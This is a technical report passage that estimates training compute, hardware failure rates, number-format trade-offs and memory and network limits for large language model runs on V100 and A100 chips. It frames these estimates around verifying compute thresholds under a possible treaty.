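BLOOM is the easiest run to check. It has 176 billion parameters, and BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, trained it on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. *BLOOM* (2022) reports 1,082,990 chip-hours, and Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives 350 billion tokens. The calculation has four steps:

1. Chip time: 1,082,990 hours × 3,600 = 3.90e9 chip-seconds.
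2. Model arithmetic: 6 × 176 billion × 350 billion = 3.70e23 FLOP.
3. Average speed: 3.70e23 / 3.90e9 = 95 TFLOP/s per chip.
4. Utilization: 95 / 312 = 30 percent.

The six in step 2 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

The chip-hours equal 384 chips running for 117 days. Both sources give the run's length as about 3.5 months, or 107 days. But BigScience started training on March 11, 2022, and Hugging Face says it ended in July, which fits 117 days better. The chip-hours therefore probably include time when the cluster was down.

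GENCI, the French agency that owns Jean Zay, reports that the chips sustained a much higher speed, 156 TFLOP/s, or half of their peak. Multiplying that speed by the chip-hours gives 6.1e23 FLOP, 64 percent more than the model needed. *BLOOM* also reports 156 TFLOP/s, but only for the fastest configuration.

Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, helps explain the rest of the gap. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports 126 TFLOP/s per chip on 2,240 A100s. It also reports that a batch of 3.9 million tokens took 60.1 seconds, which works out at only 93 TFLOP/s of model arithmetic per chip. To save memory, large runs usually discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. This adds about a third to the arithmetic, and including it brings the figure close to 126.

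If BLOOM's 156 TFLOP/s includes the same extra third, the model arithmetic ran at about 117 TFLOP/s. Slower configurations and downtime would then explain the drop from 117 to 95 TFLOP/s.

OPT-175B, which Meta built to match GPT-3, also has two totals for its training compute. Lockwood's notes on the run, *OPT 175B*, give 4.30e23 FLOP, based on Meta's logbook. Counting six operations per parameter for each of the planned 300 billion tokens gives 3.15e23 FLOP, almost exactly GPT-3's figure. A treaty with a compute threshold would have to specify which count applies, because a training run could exceed the limit on only one of them.

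### How many V100s trained GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, says the model was trained on V100s in "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft" but doesn't say how many. The usual figure of 10,000 chips for 14.8 days comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), which inferred the number of chips from an NVIDIA press release and then calculated the number of days. The same paper notes that 1,000 chips for 20 weeks would have served its purposes equally well. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) and *Astronomia ex machina* nevertheless state the 10,000 figure as fact.

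The speed is better documented. OpenAI measured 24.6 TFLOP/s per V100, a fifth of the chip's peak. Estimates of the total chip time still differ by a factor of five, mostly because they assume different speeds:

| Source | Assumed speed per V100 (TFLOP/s) | Chip-days for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| *Carbontracker* | 130 | 28,000 |
| *A Roadmap for Big Model* | about 35, implied | 105,000 |
| *Astronomia ex machina* | 28 | 130,000 |
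| *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* | 24.6, measured | 148,000 |

*Carbontracker* (2020) assumes that every chip ran at peak speed, in which case 310 V100s could have trained GPT-3 in 90 days. At the measured speed, training it in that time would have taken about 1,640 V100s. An inspector who relied on datasheet speeds would likewise overestimate what a stock of V100s could do.

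At GPT-3's utilization, a V100 delivers about 2.1e20 FLOP in 100 days, half the amount calculated earlier at 40 percent utilization. A run of 1e25 FLOP would then need about 47,000 V100s instead of 23,000. Later software might do better, as it did on the A100, but GPT-3 is the only V100 run in the table. *A Roadmap for Big Model* mentions another, in which Alibaba trained M6, a trillion-parameter model, on 480 V100s. M6 used only a small part of its parameters for each token, so its total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computing its training took.

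Sources also disagree on how many chips trained Megatron-Turing. *A Roadmap for Big Model* says the run used all 4,480 A100s in NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer, at 113 TFLOP/s each. Smith and colleagues measured that speed in their largest test, which used 3,360 chips, or three-quarters of the machine. They don't report how long the training run took. At the speeds they measured, training on 270 billion tokens would take 48 days on 2,240 chips or 35 days on 3,360.

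### What the logbooks record

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that all the chips work in step and one failure stops the whole job. Engineers therefore save regular checkpoints, copies of the model from which training can resume. Each failure erases the work done since the last checkpoint, and engineers need more time to find the fault and restart.

OPT-175B has the most detailed public record, a 114-page logbook kept by Meta's on-call engineers. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the servers and removed the suspect ones before resuming from the last checkpoint. They removed more than 100 servers from a run that needed 124 at a time, though some may have been healthy or removed more than once.

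At its top speed of 147 TFLOP/s per chip, the cluster would have finished in about 34 days. The run actually lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, or 63 calendar days, though one of its leaders described it as 56 days of training. *OPT 175B* concludes that the cluster was working only 52 to 59 percent of the time. That is probably a little too low, since the chips did not always run at top speed. (Dividing the smaller FLOP total by the same speed would give an ideal time of 25 days and make the losses look even worse, but the speed includes repeated arithmetic and the smaller total does not.)

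Hardware caused only part of the delay. The model's error sometimes rose sharply instead of falling, so engineers had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings. They also tried a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and then switched back.

BLOOM ran much more smoothly. Its cluster had one or two GPU failures a week, and the software saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each crash lost an average of 1.5 hours of training. Over 117 days, these crashes added up to between 25 and 50 hours, or 1 to 2 percent of the run. A software bug and full disks also caused several stoppages of 5 to 10 hours. The team kept 32 spare GPUs and automated most recoveries.

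Dividing total chip time by the number of failures allows a rough comparison:

| Run or cluster | Chips | Reported failures | Chip-years per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 105 or more restarts in two months | 1.6 |
| BLOOM | 384 A100s | 1–2 a week | 4–7 |
| Acme, a Chinese research data center | over 1,000 A100s | one every 1–2 days | 3–5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 128 GPUs | 1–7 a week | 0.4–2.5 |
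| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 419 in 54 days | 6 |

The Acme figure comes from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), and the Alibaba figure from *Unicron* (2024), which doesn't name the type of GPU. The operators also counted different events. For example, BLOOM's figure covers only GPU failures, while Llama 3's includes every unexpected interruption. Even so, the gap among the A100 clusters' figures is larger than the gap between the best of them and the figure for Meta's H100s.

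The time lost to interruptions depended heavily on how fast the operators recovered from them. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had almost eight unexpected interruptions a day, several times as many as the OPT training run, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports more than 90 percent effective training time. A fleet of older chips could use the same recovery software.

A cluster of 10,000 A100s that failed as often as BLOOM's, about once in five chip-years, would have between five and six failures a day. It would lose about 10 percent of its time if each failure lost 25 minutes, and more than a third if each lost 1.5 hours, as on BLOOM. Doubling the failure rate would double both losses.

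### The same chips several years later

All these records come from new or nearly new chips. Hugging Face links BLOOM's failures to the cluster being new. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models trained on a Spanish supercomputer, also notes that a brand-new cluster is more likely to contain faulty GPUs. Chips that have worked for five years are past any such early defects, so an old cluster could at first be more reliable than OPT's. The logs cannot show when wear begins to outweigh this advantage.

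More recent training runs suggest that working A100s keep their speed. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports 157 to 201 TFLOP/s per A100 on clusters of hundreds of GPUs, or 50 to 64 percent of peak. This count includes some attention arithmetic that the six-operation rule omits, but no repeated work. The low end is slightly above the best runs in the table and the high end is well above them, but clusters of hundreds of chips are easier to keep busy than clusters of thousands. Even so, a working A100 in a good cluster can probably exceed the 40 percent assumed earlier.

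Replacement parts would be a greater difficulty, because an undeclared cluster could take them only from its own stock. During BLOOM's training, Jean Zay's administrators replaced one or two failed GPUs a week from a pool of 416. That is about 13 to 25 percent a year, far more than the 0.36 percent that Delta's operators replaced. Much of the gap is probably because the cluster was new, and some of the removed chips may have been repairable. The State of AI Report still lists 416 A100s at Jean Zay, which matches BLOOM's 384 plus its 32 spares, though the entry may only repeat the original specification.

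An undeclared cluster would also need spare GPUs from the start. The BLOOM training run had 8 percent extra, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs that had 7 percent extra and hardware trouble almost every week. A pool of aging chips might need a larger share of spares.

Some failures are also hard to detect. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) traces a large majority of Falcon 180B's hardware failures to faulty A100s with corrupted rows of memory. Often the only sign was a calculation that returned no valid number, so engineers ran large test multiplications at every start to find the bad chips. Falcon's cloud provider assigned a new, anonymous set of servers after each restart, so the team could not keep a record of suspect ones. Anyone who assembled a cluster from second-hand chips would also lack that history at first.

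Cooling affects both old and new chips. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes training jobs that warmed a server room by about 5°C and caused memory and link errors. The errors occurred much less often after the operators improved the cooling.

### One well-run cluster and a pooled fleet

If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, its training run used 25,000 A100s to perform about 2e25 FLOP. That is about 1.4 percent of the A100s that probably still work, and the United States, China and the EU each have several times that number. But none of the named clusters still in service is that large. Leonardo, with 13,824 A100s, would need about five and a half months for a run of GPT-4's size, at the same utilization and with no other users.

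Each documented run used a single type of chip, and none is known to have combined old machines from several sites. Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus, and they warn that a system's theoretical speed may not reflect its usefulness for large-scale training. Google has trained across several data centers, but it used new TPUs and its own network.

Even within one building, adding chips brings diminishing returns. When Smith and colleagues went from 2,240 to 3,360 A100s, they had 50 percent more chips but trained only 35 percent faster. Each copy of their model occupied 280 chips in 35 stages, and data passed through the stages as on an assembly line. At the start and end of every batch, some stages had nothing to do. The share of time in use is:

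**efficiency = pieces of work / (pieces of work + stages − 1)**

With eight copies of the model, each handled 240 text sequences per batch. If every sequence is one piece of work, the efficiency is 240 / 274, or 88 percent. With twelve copies, each handled 160 sequences, and the efficiency falls to 82 percent. This drop accounts for more than half of the loss Smith and colleagues measured. Larger batches would reduce the idle time, but beyond a certain size they make the model worse.

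These teams also had the advantage of expert help. NVIDIA and Microsoft built Megatron-Turing themselves, on NVIDIA's own supercomputer. BLOOM's team could call on engineers from both companies, more than half a dozen full-time staff at Hugging Face, and the administrators of Jean Zay. Hugging Face describes the two months before training as the hardest part, because some faults appeared only when all 48 servers ran together. Much of what those engineers learned is now public, so a team starting today would need less help, but it would still have to solve problems specific to its own machines.

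The public record probably makes success look easier than it was, because developers rarely describe abandoned runs. It is also incomplete. Pilz and colleagues' dataset contains only about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs, and Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI could identify the training hardware for just 38 percent of notable closed models.

The chip-hours in the table cover only the final run. Zhang and colleagues estimate that experiments, comparison models and downtime roughly doubled OPT's carbon footprint. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says that research and development can take ten times as much computing as the final model. Published methods would save a state some of that work. But if it also had to experiment on undeclared chips, a reserve just large enough for the final run would be too small, or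 the project would take much longer.

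## Training experiments on number formats and the cost of lacking BF16 and FP8

The best-documented training runs of 2020 to 2023 used 16-bit formats. Many developers have since moved most of their matrix multiplication to 8 bits, and NVIDIA has trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in 4 bits. The V100 and A100 have no tensor cores for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers, and the V100 also lacks BF16. A missing format can slow training, make the finished model worse, or make the run more likely to fail.

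### Range and precision

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, the exponent bits set the scale, and the mantissa bits store the digits. More exponent bits widen the range of values a format can hold, and more mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighboring values.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Next value above 1 | First NVIDIA chip here with tensor cores for it |
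|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.1e-5 | 1.001 | V100 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4e38 | 1.2e-38 | 1.008 | A100 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 1.125 | H100 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 6.1e-5 | 1.25 | H100 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | B200 |

Later chips keep the 16-bit formats, so an H100 can also train in FP16 or BF16. Unlike the V100, the TPU v3 and v4 support BF16, which Google's TPUs had before any NVIDIA chip did.

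Training software uses a number called a gradient to adjust each parameter. If a gradient is 1e-8, FP16 rounds it to zero, because the smallest positive number FP16 can hold is about 6e-8, and the gradient has no effect on the parameter. BF16 stores it as 1.001e-8. FP16 is more accurate for a value such as 1.003, which it stores as 1.0029 and BF16 rounds to 1.

### Loss scaling and the move to BF16

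A remedy for vanishing gradients appeared in the year of the V100's launch. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, used the fact that every gradient is proportional to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Multiplying the loss by a factor S therefore multiplies every gradient by S. In the version now in common use, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the software adjusts S as training proceeds:

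1. Multiply the loss by S, for example 65,536.
2. Calculate the gradients in FP16. The gradient of 1e-8 becomes 6.6e-4, which FP16 can store accurately.
3. Divide the gradients by S to restore their true size.
4. Look for infinite or invalid values, which appear when a scaled gradient exceeds 65,504. If there are any, skip this update and lower S.
5. Otherwise, update a master copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format, and round it to FP16 for the next step. After many steps without an overflow, raise S.

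The master copy is necessary because most updates are tiny, and FP16 can lose an update if the weight is more than about 2,000 times larger than the update. When Narang and colleagues updated a speech model's FP16 weights directly, its accuracy fell by 80 percent in relative terms, while a version with an FP32 master copy matched full FP32 training. One of their image-detection networks diverged without loss scaling, meaning that its error rose and did not recover. Scaling the loss by a factor of 8 prevented this, and many of their other networks needed no scaling.

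Loss scaling shifts FP16's range without widening it. With a scaling factor of 65,536, any gradient above about 1 overflows. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an extreme example in which every gradient in a network's first layer rounds to zero without scaling, and 35.9 percent still do at 65,536. Keeping all of them nonzero requires a factor of about 268 million, at which any gradient above 0.00024 would overflow.

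The largest speech model in the 2017 experiments had 215 million parameters, and FP16 proved much harder to use on models hundreds of times larger. Before training BLOOM, BigScience tried 104-billion-parameter models in FP16 on V100s, and they diverged irreversibly. The team suspected that FP16's narrow range was the cause and trained BLOOM in BF16 on A100s. Meta used FP16 for OPT-175B, whose logbook records a troubled run. OpenAI completed GPT-3 on V100s, so training a model of that size on them is possible, but it has not published a log of any problems it had.

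*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) gives another reason for the switch to BF16. With loss scaling, all the chips in a cluster have to synchronize before each update to check whether any of them had an overflow and to set a common value of S. BF16 has the same range as FP32, so developers could adopt it without loss scaling, and it soon became the standard.

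A V100 owner could avoid FP16 by training in FP32, but would lose most of the chip's speed. According to Narang and colleagues, GPUs of that period were two to eight times as fast in FP16 as in FP32.

### What FP8 and 4-bit training do to quality

Before DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, no large open model had used FP8 for training, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used FP8 for all three matrix multiplications in each linear layer, one to process the data and two to calculate gradients. Most of the arithmetic takes place in these layers.

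FP8's range is so narrow that software has to rescale numbers to fit it, usually with a single factor for a whole table. One unusually large value then pushes all the others toward zero. DeepSeek instead used a separate factor for every 128 activations (the network's intermediate results) and for every 128-by-128 block of weights, so an outlier could distort only the values in its own group.

DeepSeek also had to compensate for the tensor cores of its H800s, which kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's code therefore moved the partial sum to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 terms and continued adding in FP32. DeepSeek kept attention, normalization, the input and output layers, and the step that chooses between experts in BF16 or FP32.

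DeepSeek compared this recipe with BF16 on two models, of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about 1 trillion tokens. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss, a difference DeepSeek considers normal random variation. DeepSeek has kept using FP8 since, and lists its V4 base models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, as mostly FP8.

How well FP8 training works depends on the training recipe. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed custom code if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money. It also warns that new methods may work well only on the familiar models that developers used to tune them. In *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026), an untuned FP8 run on a newer AMD chip had a loss up to 36 percent higher than the BF16 loss.

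NVIDIA has since introduced a 4-bit format, NVFP4. Each 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. The format adds an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers and another factor for the whole table of numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) tested it on a 12-billion-parameter model. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit recipes on two other models, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a full-scale run. The results table compares their losses with those of higher-precision training and includes DeepSeek's result.

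| Model | Tokens | Format tested | Compared with | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek test models, 16B and 230B | about 1 trillion | FP8 | BF16 | under 0.25% |
| NVIDIA, 12B | 10 trillion | 4-bit | FP8 | under 1%, rising to just over 1.5% |
| NVIDIA, 8B | 1 trillion | 4-bit | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| NVIDIA, 30B | 1 trillion | 4-bit | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550B | 20 trillion | 4-bit | short BF16 continuations | under 0.4% on average |

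These differences in loss barely affected what the models could do. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 percent for the version trained in FP8, though it did about three points worse on coding. NVIDIA also tried switching Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model in the same family as Ultra, to 8 bits late in training. This improved the loss but not the test scores, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

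All these runs kept the most sensitive parts of the network in higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker recipes often looked better early on and that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests of a new format can be misleading.

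Nemotron 3 Ultra's training diverged twice. The first divergence came after about 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA traced it to adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, and switching to FP32 solved the problem. The second came at around 16 trillion tokens and remains unexplained. It persisted when NVIDIA switched everything to BF16, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause. NVIDIA avoided it by returning to an earlier checkpoint, lowering the learning rate sooner and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens.

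Almost all of these experiments use BF16 as the baseline for judging the smaller format. An A100 can train the same model in BF16 and should get a result at least as good, but without FP8 the training takes more time and memory.

### How much speed the A100 loses

On paper, FP8 doubles an H100's speed, which is why an A100 counts as only 0.16 of an H100 training in FP8, compared with 0.32 if both use BF16. Whole training runs gain much less:

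- *Delta-Matching* (2026) cites a speedup of about 1.7 times on Hopper chips for matrix multiplication alone.
- *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that FP8 cut training time by 7 to 22 percent, a speedup of 1.08 to 1.28 times.
- *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports a 15 percent gain in utilization for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model.
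- *FP8-RL* (2026) found no significant speedup in the training part of reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model.

The gains are small because much of a training step stays in higher precision, and converting numbers to FP8 takes time. If matrix multiplication took up 60 percent of a BF16 step and became 1.7 times as fast, the step would take 75 percent as long as before.

If FP8 speeds up H100 training by 1.08 to 1.28 times, as in the published examples, an A100 delivers 25 to 29 percent of the training throughput of an H100 using FP8, assuming both chips would reach the same utilization in BF16. That range is closer to the BF16 ratio than to the FP8 ratio. The largest developers may have better software than these examples used, but even the full 1.7-times speedup would leave the A100 at 19 percent.

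The B200 could gain more from small formats. In BF16, it matches about eight A100s. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* rates the tensor cores in NVIDIA's GB200 as running four times as fast in 4-bit formats as in BF16, so on paper one B200 could do the work of 32 A100s. If 4-bit training spreads, the A100's disadvantage will grow, though probably by less than fourfold, because 4-bit training runs still do part of the work in higher precision.

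FP8 also saves memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the saving at about 16 GB per chip when training DeepSeek-V3. The A100 lacks FP8, so developers using it would have to save that memory another way. That is a fifth of the memory on the 80 GB version and two-fifths on the 40 GB version.

### Where FP16 can be steadier than BF16

FP16's extra precision can help in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers, called rollouts, and a program scores them. The training software then makes the better answers more likely. Developers usually generate the rollouts with one piece of software and calculate the gradients with another. Both use the same weights, but they round differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for each token. Over a long answer, these differences accumulate and distort the gradients.

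Qi and colleagues blamed BF16, which rounds numbers eight times as coarsely as FP16. They used eight A100s to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve some of the time. In BF16, a standard method collapsed after peaking at 73 percent accuracy in one software framework and 84 percent in another. The best BF16 method reached 95 percent, and FP16 reached 99 percent. Training was also more stable in FP16 for models with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters.

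Later experiments support only part of this. *Relax* (2026) found that FP16 reduced the mismatch between the two programs 7.7-fold on a 4-billion-parameter model and sped up early learning, but FP16 and BF16 runs ended with about the same reward. In *Beyond Precision* (2026), FP16 runs collapsed much as BF16 runs did, and lowering the learning rate on a schedule stabilized training.

*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same model and problems. The collapse occurred only when a particular compiler optimization was active in the rollout software, and turning it off lengthened each step by less than 2 percent. Even when the two programs agreed exactly, the model still learned in fewer steps with FP16 than with BF16.

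The reason is that updates in reinforcement learning are often too small to register in BF16. A typical weight in this model was 0.025, and a typical update was 0.000001. The BF16 copy of that weight changes only after about 61 updates in the same direction, while the FP16 copy changes after about eight. After the first four updates, 9.2 percent of the weights had changed in FP16 but only 1.2 percent in BF16. Nazemi and colleagues closed the gap with FP16 by rounding the BF16 weights up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that small updates had an effect on average.

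These results weaken the objection to using FP16 on V100s for reinforcement learning with models of up to about 30 billion parameters, although none of the four studies reports a test on V100s. The results give V100s no advantage over newer chips, which also run FP16 at full speed. FP16 may still fail on larger models. When Nazemi and colleagues tried it on a 397-billion-parameter model doing software engineering tasks, values overflowed frequently even with S at only 1,024, and each overflow wasted the rollouts generated for that update.

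### Software that no longer supports the V100

NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* for version 13.0 of its programming platform (August 2025) list support for every chip generation from Turing to Blackwell. This excludes the V100, which belongs to Volta, the generation just before Turing. According to the NVIDIA notice quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to drop CUDA support for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, developers can still build programs for the V100 with the 12.x toolkits, but the V100 will get no further improvements. Programs that already run on a V100 keep working when a new toolkit comes out.

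The effects take longer to reach PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that the developers wanted to update cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, whose newer versions had dropped Volta. They kept a separate build for older chips, based on CUDA 12.6. PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)* confirms that this build still supported Volta in 2026. A V100 owner can therefore run a recent version of PyTorch, but with older NVIDIA libraries.

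The V100 loses more from lacking the fastest routines for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. FlashAttention-2 needs an A100 or newer, and FlashAttention-3 is written for the H100's generation. NVIDIA's *Functionality* page for one of its current tools for writing such routines covers the A100 and later generations but not the V100. Older methods give the same results but are slower or need more memory. GPT-3 was trained on V100s before any version of FlashAttention existed, so V100s can train a large model without it.

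CUDA 13 and PyTorch's main builds still support the A100, but some new code already doesn't run on it. Since the H100, NVIDIA has offered features specific to one generation, and programs compiled to use them run only on the exact type of chip they target. The A100 needs a separate version, which developers are less likely to write and tune as they move to newer chips. NVIDIA dropped support for the V100 eight years after its launch. On the same schedule, support for the A100 would end in 2028.

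## Measured limits of memory and network links

A chip can work near its peak speed only if the model fits in memory and data from other chips arrives in time. Many recent large models need a lot of memory and fast links between chips because they use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary, or dense, model with 37 billion parameters, but the chips have to store 18 times as many parameters.

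### How many chips it takes to hold a model

A model takes up far more memory during training than afterwards. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) gives the usual requirement for 16-bit training with Adam, a standard optimizer:

- 2 bytes per parameter for the weights
- 2 bytes for the gradients
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit master copy of the weights
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients

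That makes 16 bytes per parameter. Dividing the total by the memory of one chip gives the smallest number of chips that can hold the model:

| Model | Memory needed | V100 (32 GB) | A100 (40 GB) | A100 (80 GB) | B200 (186 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 6.5 TB | 203 | 162 | 81 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 685 billion | 11.0 TB | 343 | 274 | 137 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V4, 1.6 trillion | 25.6 TB | 800 | 640 | 320 | 138 |

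Real runs need more memory than the table shows, because it leaves out activations, which chips store until they have calculated the gradients. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts activations at 5.6 TB for the Llama model with sequences of about 8,000 tokens. It also allows 4 bytes for each gradient, which brings the total to 12.9 TB. That would fill 403 V100s or 161 of the larger A100s, but it just fits in one 72-chip Blackwell rack.

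MoE models produce especially large activations. *X-MoE* (Yuan, Dash and colleagues, 2025) explains that designers now split each expert into several smaller ones and send every token to more of them. The arithmetic stays the same, but the chips have to store more copies of each token. NVIDIA calculated that DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips needs 199.5 GB per chip, including 131 GB for activations. Adding pipeline stages or spreading the experts over more chips doesn't shrink the activations. NVIDIA got the total below 80 GB partly by recalculating some results, moving others to the server's main memory, and using FP8, which the A100 lacks.

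The world's old chips have more than enough memory in total. One copy of the 1.6-trillion-parameter model would need at least 800 V100s, a tiny part of the 300,000 or so that probably still work. However, the copy would be spread across at least 100 eight-chip V100 servers, or 40 servers with the larger A100s, compared with two Blackwell racks, and the chips that share it have to exchange data throughout training.

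### What the chips send one another

Developers combine four ways of dividing the work:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The groups combine their gradients once per batch. By the calculation of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, each copy receives almost two numbers per parameter.
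- **Tensor parallelism** divides each table of weights among several chips. They have to add up their partial results within every layer before any of them can continue.
- **Pipeline parallelism**, the assembly-line method used for Megatron-Turing, assigns different layers to different chips. Each chip passes only its activations to the next, which creates little traffic.
- **Expert parallelism** puts different experts on different chips. In every MoE layer, the chips send each token to its experts and then send the results back.

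Chips using data parallelism can also divide some of the stored data among themselves. In an example from *ZeRO* (2019), a 7.5-billion-parameter model needs 120 GB on every chip if each one stores everything, but 31.4 GB if 64 chips divide the optimizer's data. That would just fit on a 32 GB V100, with almost no room for activations.

Tensor parallelism works best inside a server, where NVLink is 5 to 10 times as fast as the network between servers. Expert traffic is harder to keep inside one server, because a large model's experts don't fit on eight chips.

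A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each chip processes 4,096 tokens, each token consists of 7,000 16-bit numbers, and the router sends it to eight experts spread evenly over 64 chips. With eight chips per server, seven-eighths of the traffic leaves the server:

4,096 × 8 × 7,000 × 2 bytes × 7/8 ≈ 0.4 GB

Returning the results takes another 0.4 GB. The next table compares the time for this traffic with the time for the layer's arithmetic. It assumes that the layer uses 600 million parameters per token, about the average for DeepSeek-V3, and that the chips calculate at half their peak 16-bit speed.

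| System | Chips joined by NVLink | Their combined memory | Link speed for expert traffic, per chip | Arithmetic | Expert traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 server | 8 | 256 GB | 12.5 GB/s | 79 ms | 64 ms |
| A100 server | 8 | 640 GB | 25 GB/s | 32 ms | 32 ms |
| H100 server | 8 | 640 GB | 50 GB/s | 10 ms | 16 ms |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 13,400 GB | 900 GB/s | 4 ms | 1 ms |

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) gives the link speeds for the three servers. The A100 has a faster network relative to its arithmetic speed than the H100, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting. The large change came with the 72-chip rack, which keeps all expert traffic on NVLink. NVIDIA reports a similar pattern in practice, with expert traffic taking about 20 percent of training time inside such a rack and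 40 to 60 percent across eight-chip servers, unless engineers reduce or hide it.

Better software can recover part of that time. Yuan and colleagues found that up to 75 percent of the token copies were redundant, because several of a token's experts were often in the same server, which needed only one copy. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a similar method that treats traffic within and between servers differently. The method raised training speed by about 15 percent when the experts were spread over 16 chips.

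### Utilization on A100 and V100 clusters

Fernandez and colleagues ran the same Llama 2 workload on A100s and H100s. The A100s reached 59.7 percent of their peak speed, or 186 TFLOP/s, and the H100s reached 40.8 percent, or 404 TFLOP/s. An A100 did 46 percent as much work per second as an H100, although its peak speed is only 32 percent as high. H100-equivalents based on peak speed therefore understate what A100s can do on dense models like this one in BF16.

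Larger dense training runs on A100s have also achieved high utilization. *Skywork* (2023) reports 56.5 percent utilization for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 A800s. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.5 percent for LLaMA 65B on 2,048 A100s, slightly above the figure derived from the model's total chip-hours.

Utilization usually falls as a cluster grows. Fernandez and colleagues found that speed per chip dropped 37 percent as an H100 cluster grew from 128 to 2,048 chips. In another test, they divided a fixed-size batch among more chips, and utilization fell from 40 percent on 16 chips to less than 15 percent on 256. That test used a very small batch, but an old fleet would have a milder form of this problem because it needs many more chips for the same run, so each chip gets a smaller part of the batch.

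High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100s uses cheaper networking than NVIDIA's own A100 servers. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes servers in which eight chips share a single 200-gigabit network card, an eighth of the network capacity in NVIDIA's server. High-Flyer also bought the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot, which multiplies matrices at 220 TFLOP/s, compared with 263 for the version in NVIDIA's server. The company later added NVLink between pairs of chips.

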